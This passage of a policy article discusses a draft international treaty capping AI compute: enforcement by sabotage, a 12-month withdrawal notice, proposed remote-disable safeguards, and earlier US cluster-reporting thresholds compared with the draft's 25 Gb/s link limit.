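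The enforcement provisions may be harder to accept than any cap. If a country appears to be developing prohibited AI and sanctions fail, the draft would let other countries sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. The parties would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as a provocation. A cap could be part of a much milder agreement, but Scher and colleagues doubt that one would work.

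A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its large clusters from its territory or destroy them under supervision. The notice period is in line with older treaties such as the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year. But a government that has decided to build prohibited AI has little reason to give up its chips first. With 100,000 H100s and the fast links switched back on, it could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours.

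Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Governments could also keep the most important data centres in third countries. Each safeguard would give more real warning than a notice period, but would let a rival turn off part of a country's economy.

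The United States has considered related measures, but not a cap that two countries would impose on each other. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas about capped sets of chips, but its request concerned only exports. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, used link speed to define which clusters owners had to report. Its threshold was 100 Gb/s, or 300 Gb/s in Rahman's account of the order and a rule proposed to implement it. Both figures are well above the 25 Gb/s in the draft agreement.
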